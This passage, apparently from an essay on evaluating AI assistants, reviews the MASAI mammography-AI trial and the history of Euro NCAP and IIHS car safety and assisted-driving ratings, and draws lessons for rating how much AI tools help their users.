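| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists without it, with 44% fewer readings, and cleared the same share of healthy women. These results are far better than those from the older software in American clinics.

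The 12% fall in interval cancers is less certain than some headlines implied. There were about 82 cases with AI and 93 without it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer cases to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. However, AusDoc reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types in the AI group, which would be an important benefit if further trials confirm it.

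People have drawn two lessons from these figures. Kristina Lång, who led the research team, told AuntMinnie that support from AI can help radiologists to "safely and efficiently increase the sensitivity in screening". The medical reference service epocrates concluded that one radiologist with AI may be a viable alternative to two. Both are right, because the radiologist who reads the mammogram does better work with AI, and for most women a second radiologist no longer reads it.

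The idea of replacing the second reader with software predates current AI tools. A British trial in 2008 found that one reader with computer-aided detection caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers caught 199. In *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research and judged it insufficient to settle the question.

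The effect on radiologists depends on the hospital. In a news release quoted by AJMC, Gommers suggested that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. A programme short of radiologists could move them to that work, while one under pressure to cut costs could employ fewer. The trial did not track radiologists' jobs, and its workload measure would be the same in both cases.

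MASAI also can't provide an uplift score in the usual sense, because no woman had her mammogram read by one radiologist without AI. American hospitals need to compare one radiologist with AI to one without, since a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram there and AI can't save them a second reading. The trial also didn't separate the effects of the software's two jobs, deciding how many radiologists should read each mammogram and showing them where to look. A future trial could hide the software's marks for a random half of the women while keeping the same rule for who gets a second reader. If radiologists found fewer cancers in that half, the difference would be due to the marks.

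## Car safety ratings and grades for driver assistance

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) cannot keep a car off the market, as the FDA can with imaging software if the evidence for it is poor. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results as star ratings, and relies on buyers to act on them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, does much the same in the United States. Both have changed how companies build cars, and both now rate systems that share the driving with a person.

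### The first stars

Before Euro NCAP, European law required only one full-scale crash test, which a car passed or failed based on how far the steering wheel moved. The test used no dummies and nobody published the results, according to *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) by The AA, a founding member of the programme.

Euro NCAP announced its first results on 4 February 1997, for seven small cars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) lists the ratings. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100, a top seller, got one.

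Manufacturers protested that no car could ever get four stars and that they would have to build cars like battering rams. Euro NCAP (1997) noted that five months later the Volvo S40 got four stars, the only one of 13 family cars in its group to do so. This proved the manufacturers wrong, but it did not show that ratings could change a design, because nobody redesigns a car in five months. The Rover 100 is better evidence of commercial pressure. It met every legal requirement and could have stayed on sale until 2003, but The AA reports that it was off the market in less than six months.

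Ratings then rose as new models replaced the ones Euro NCAP had tested. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars, after Euro NCAP added a test of a sideways crash into a pole and made a fifth star available. Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) write in *The European New Car Assessment Programme*, a history by people from Euro NCAP and its member organisations, that manufacturers began to sponsor tests of their own cars and came to see five stars as the goal for every new model. By 2017, nine in ten cars sold in Europe had a rating.

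New European crash standards also applied to new designs from October 1998 and to existing ones from October 2003, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard 1998). Ward, in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, credits those standards with halving car occupant deaths in Europe. Global NCAP's figure of more than 78,000 lives saved covers the same years and doesn't separate the effect of the standards from that of the ratings. But meeting the legal minimum earned only about one star, so the law alone does not explain why manufacturers went on to build four- and five-star cars.

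Euro NCAP also rated pedestrian protection from the start, but manufacturers barely responded. By late 2001 only three cars had earned three stars for it, while 65 had two and 14 had one, according to Hansard. Adrian Hobbs of Euro NCAP said in an article by Peter Chapman that the programme "only works if manufacturers take the bait", and that they would do so if the public asked for pedestrian protection. However, car buyers are seldom the ones this protection helps. Innovations such as pop-up bonnets that cushion a pedestrian stayed rare until 2009, when Euro NCAP combined its separate ratings into one and the European Union passed a law on pedestrian protection.

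### Whether the stars predict injuries

A crash test is a surrogate measure that uses a dummy in place of a person, so its value depends on whether people in highly rated cars are hurt less often on real roads. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, checked this with Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars. For each star level, they divided the number of injured drivers in the rated cars by the number of injured drivers in the other cars.

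In the 59 crashes that involved a four-star car and seriously injured or killed at least one driver, 31 of the victims were in the four-star cars and 48 in the others, a ratio of 0.65. Comparing drivers in the same collision largely controls for the road, the weather and the severity of the impact, but not for weight, because the heavier car slows down less abruptly. Lie and Tingvall therefore corrected the ratios by 7% for every 100 kilograms.

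| Euro NCAP stars | Ratio for serious and fatal injuries | With the effect of weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The study found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or none. Part of this difference came from the cars' weight, which the stars don't measure. After adjusting for weight, four-star cars were 21% safer than two-star cars, down from about 30%. The ratings did not predict minor injuries.

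Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues later analysed 202,360 two-car crashes in Sweden in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*. The risk of death was 40% (±16 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower. No car had five stars before 2001, so the five-star cars were probably newer on average, and some of the difference may reflect general progress in car design.

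These studies show that the stars are informative, but they can't show that the stars made cars safer, because a manufacturer that already cares about safety will also do well in the tests. Lie and Tingvall make this point themselves, and add that a car designed entirely to get a good result might not perform well on the road.

### The untested side of the car

IIHS found that manufacturers had strengthened some cars mainly where it tested them. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour with only the outer quarter of its front. Such a crash bypasses the car's main impact-absorbing structure. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side because every car has a driver. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

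IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). All seven had a good rating for the driver. For the passenger, IIHS would have rated one good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Two models had visible reinforcements on one side only. Two others looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side.

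This result reflects badly on the rating, but it is also the best evidence that ratings change designs. New laws, better steel and a general concern for safety would have helped both front seats, so a gap between two sides of the same car suggests that engineers were responding to the test. This comparison is close to the experiment that would settle whether AI benchmarks direct effort, in which some scores are published and others are kept private. The sample was small. The steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side a little in any car, but that would hardly account for 13 inches.

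IIHS also repeated an older test, with a 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other model, and both models did well. Organisations in countries that drive on the left already ran that test on the opposite side, so manufacturers who sold worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. But only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

IIHS responded by introducing a passenger-side rating in 2017 and making a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating, as FenderBender (2018) reported. Euro NCAP had dealt with a similar problem inside the car. Its dummies' knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, so manufacturers cleared hard objects from those areas and often left them elsewhere. Euro NCAP's inspectors then began examining the whole dashboard and deducting points for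 any hazard within reach. An evaluator of AI assistants could likewise change the type of user in its tests without notice.

### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Many cars can now steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead while the driver remains responsible. Better automation can make these cars more dangerous if it leads the driver to stop watching the road. To address this, Euro NCAP introduced a grade in 2020 that counts a car's assistance only to the extent that the car also keeps the driver involved.

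Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026) sets out the current rule. A car gets up to 100 points for each of three things: Vehicle Assistance, which is how well it controls speed and steering; Driver Engagement, which is how well it informs, monitors and cooperates with the driver; and Safety Backup, which is what it does when a sensor fails, a driver passes out or a collision is imminent. Then:

Assistance Competence = min(Vehicle Assistance, Driver Engagement)

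Total = Assistance Competence + Safety Backup

where min means the lower of the two. A total of 160 out of 200 earns the grade "very good", 140 "good", 120 "moderate" and 100 "entry".

The Tesla Model 3 shows the effect. In Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model 3* (2020), it scored 95 for Safety Backup but only 36 for Assistance Competence. Euro NCAP considered its Vehicle Assistance excellent, so the 36 must be its engagement score. Its total was 131, which earned a moderate grade. The table applies the current rule to that car and two hypothetical improvements, using invented Vehicle Assistance figures.

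| Version | Vehicle Assistance | Driver Engagement | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 85 | 36 | 36 | 95 | 131 | Moderate |
| Better automation | 95 | 36 | 36 | 95 | 131 | Moderate |
| Better engagement | 85 | 65 | 65 | 95 | 160 | Very good |

A car that drives no better can rise two grades by involving its driver more, but ten more points for automation add nothing to its grade. If Euro NCAP averaged the scores for automation and driver involvement, Tesla could have raised its grade by improving the automation alone. Euro NCAP graded the Audi Q8, BMW 3 Series and Mercedes GLE very good in the same round, according to Inquirer Technology's *Assisted driving and safety*.

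The 2026 protocol divides Driver Engagement into four equal parts:

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 25 | A name, advertising and instructions that don't exaggerate what the system does |
| System status | 25 | A clear, constant display of what the car is controlling |
| Driver monitoring | 25 | Noticing when the driver lets go of the wheel, looks away or uses a phone |
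| Driving collaboration | 25 | Letting the driver steer without a struggle |

For the last part, testers steer the car as if to avoid a pothole, with the steering assistance on and then off, and compare the force needed. They also check that the assistance continues after the correction. A car loses points if the assistance resists the driver's steering or switches off whenever the driver touches the wheel. Under driver monitoring, a manufacturer can earn a bonus if the car locks the driver out of assisted mode for the rest of the trip after three distractions within half an hour.

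The system's name earns 10 engagement points if it contains a word such as "assist", none if it contains "auto" or "pilot", and five otherwise. Scoring the name may be defensible, since a misleading name can affect how people drive, but a manufacturer could gain 10 points by renaming the system without changing the car.

Euro NCAP publishes the grade separately from the stars. Since 2026, however, a car with assisted driving must get at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for collaboration, or it loses all the driver monitoring points in its star rating. Poor results in the assisted driving assessment can therefore count against a car's star rating, even though few buyers are likely to look up the grade.

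The minimum rule would suit many AI assistants. An evaluator could score the quality of a system's advice and how well its users notice its mistakes, then report the lower score. But taking the lower score makes sense only if the two scales match. Euro NCAP treats 65 points of assistance as equivalent to 65 of engagement because its experts allotted the points that way, and nobody has derived that equivalence from crashes. The rule is also appropriate only if the person's attention is still needed. If a system is almost never wrong, the rule would penalise its developer for inattention that does little harm.

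### IIHS's ratings of safeguards

American regulators set no rules for partial driving automation, IIHS president David Harkey said in CleanTechnica's *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla* (2024). IIHS published its own ratings in March 2024. Unlike Euro NCAP's, they give no credit for how well the car drives. They cover only the safeguards against misuse and inattention because there is little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

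IIHS engineers imitate a bad driver by covering the monitoring camera, looking down, taking their hands off the wheel, or holding a foam block the size of a phone. Within 10 seconds, the car should give both a visible warning and one the driver can hear or feel. Before 20 seconds, it should add a third kind of warning or begin to slow down, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing regardless. It should then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. The driver should have to start or confirm every lane change, and the system should not work with the seat belt undone or automatic emergency braking switched off.

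Of 14 systems from nine brands, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Counting the ratings by category in IIHS's full table shows where they failed:

| Category | Good | Acceptable or marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Lane changes | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Resuming after a stop | 7 | 4 | 3 |
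| Cooperative steering | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety features | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The best system, Lexus's Teammate, first warned the test driver four seconds after the driver looked away and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven other systems had not given two kinds of warning after 15 seconds. For almost every requirement, at least one system did well, which showed that the technology existed. Harkey thought a software update could fix some of the faults.

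IIHS expected rapid improvement, but its ratings do not show it. In January 2026 it still listed the same 14 systems with their original ratings. Some manufacturers were already changing their software in 2024, and the Tesla systems IIHS had tested predated a recall in December 2023. Manufacturers may have fixed many problems since the tests, but buyers could not tell from the table, and a company that had fixed its system got no credit for it.

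The safeguards also don't count towards IIHS's awards. The 2026 requirements cover crash protection, headlights and crash prevention (IIHS, 2026). Manufacturers don't always need an award as an incentive. According to IIHS, more than 70% of 2025 models did acceptably or better in a new test of automatic braking before the test counted towards an award. But manufacturers had good reason to expect that it soon would, and automatic braking is easier to sell than repeated reminders to pay attention.

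Both ratings reward features that ought to keep a driver attentive, but neither measures whether ordinary drivers pay attention or avoid more crashes, so neither is quite an assistive metric. A direct test would put ordinary drivers on a closed track for an hour, half with the automation on and half with it off, and then roll a foam obstacle into the road. The system's uplift would be the difference between the two groups in the share of drivers who avoided the obstacle. Researchers could run this test with a few cars from each grade to find out whether the cheaper inspection predicts the result, as Lie and Tingvall did for star ratings.

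### What would carry over to AI models

Car safety ratings worked partly because someone other than the manufacturer ran the tests and could afford them. Euro NCAP spent about €160 million in its first 20 years, not counting the cars, and published over 630 ratings, or roughly €250,000 for each. Testing people with AI could cost less. The half-hour online trial outlined for AISI, with 930 people per product, would cost about €14,000 in participants' pay at an assumed €30 an hour. Staff and grading would add to this, but keeping ratings current is a bigger obstacle than money, because a developer can replace a model within months, while a car's structure may stay the same for years. Car ratings now have the same problem with software. Euro NCAP recorded the exact version of Autopilot it tested and warned that Tesla could change it remotely.

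Cars are also easier to compare than AI models. They all carry people on the same roads, so testers can use the same barrier and set of dummies for every car. AI models serve nurses, programmers and clerks, and the best one for a programmer may be the worst for a nurse. An AI rating would therefore have to be specific to an occupation, or at least to a type of task. It would also need simulated users in place of dummies, and these are not as well validated. Researchers have compared crash-test results with thousands of injuries on the road, but there is no comparable record for simulated users.

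The pedestrian ratings show that a rating's effect depends heavily on who benefits. A parent buying a car wants it to protect the family inside, but an employer buying an AI assistant may care more about the wage bill than about whether staff understand its answers, and the staff usually have no say. The same problem arose when hospitals bought electronic records systems. I expect an assistive rating to have most effect where people choose tools for themselves, as many programmers and self-employed professionals do, or where the buyer pays for users' mistakes.

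Insurers steadily support car ratings because they pay for crashes whoever is to blame. No industry pays in the same way when an assistant misleads an office worker. The cost is spread among employers and customers, who may never trace it to the software. Malpractice insurers for doctors and lawyers come closest. They could fund tests of the assistants their clients use and charge lower premiums to clients who use highly rated ones, though they would first need evidence that the ratings predicted claims.

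Driverless taxis, which grew out of the work behind DARPA's contests, fall outside both ratings. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) covers only systems that need a driver. If Euro NCAP applied its formula to a driverless taxi, the taxi would score zero for Driver Engagement and could get no more than 100 points, the lowest grade, even if it crashed less often than any human. Such a vehicle needs a standalone test, such as comparing its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers on the same streets. AI companies sell the same model as both an assistant and an unattended agent. A rating body would need to test both uses and publish the results side by side, because a company with a poor assistive score could otherwise avoid the rating by removing the user.
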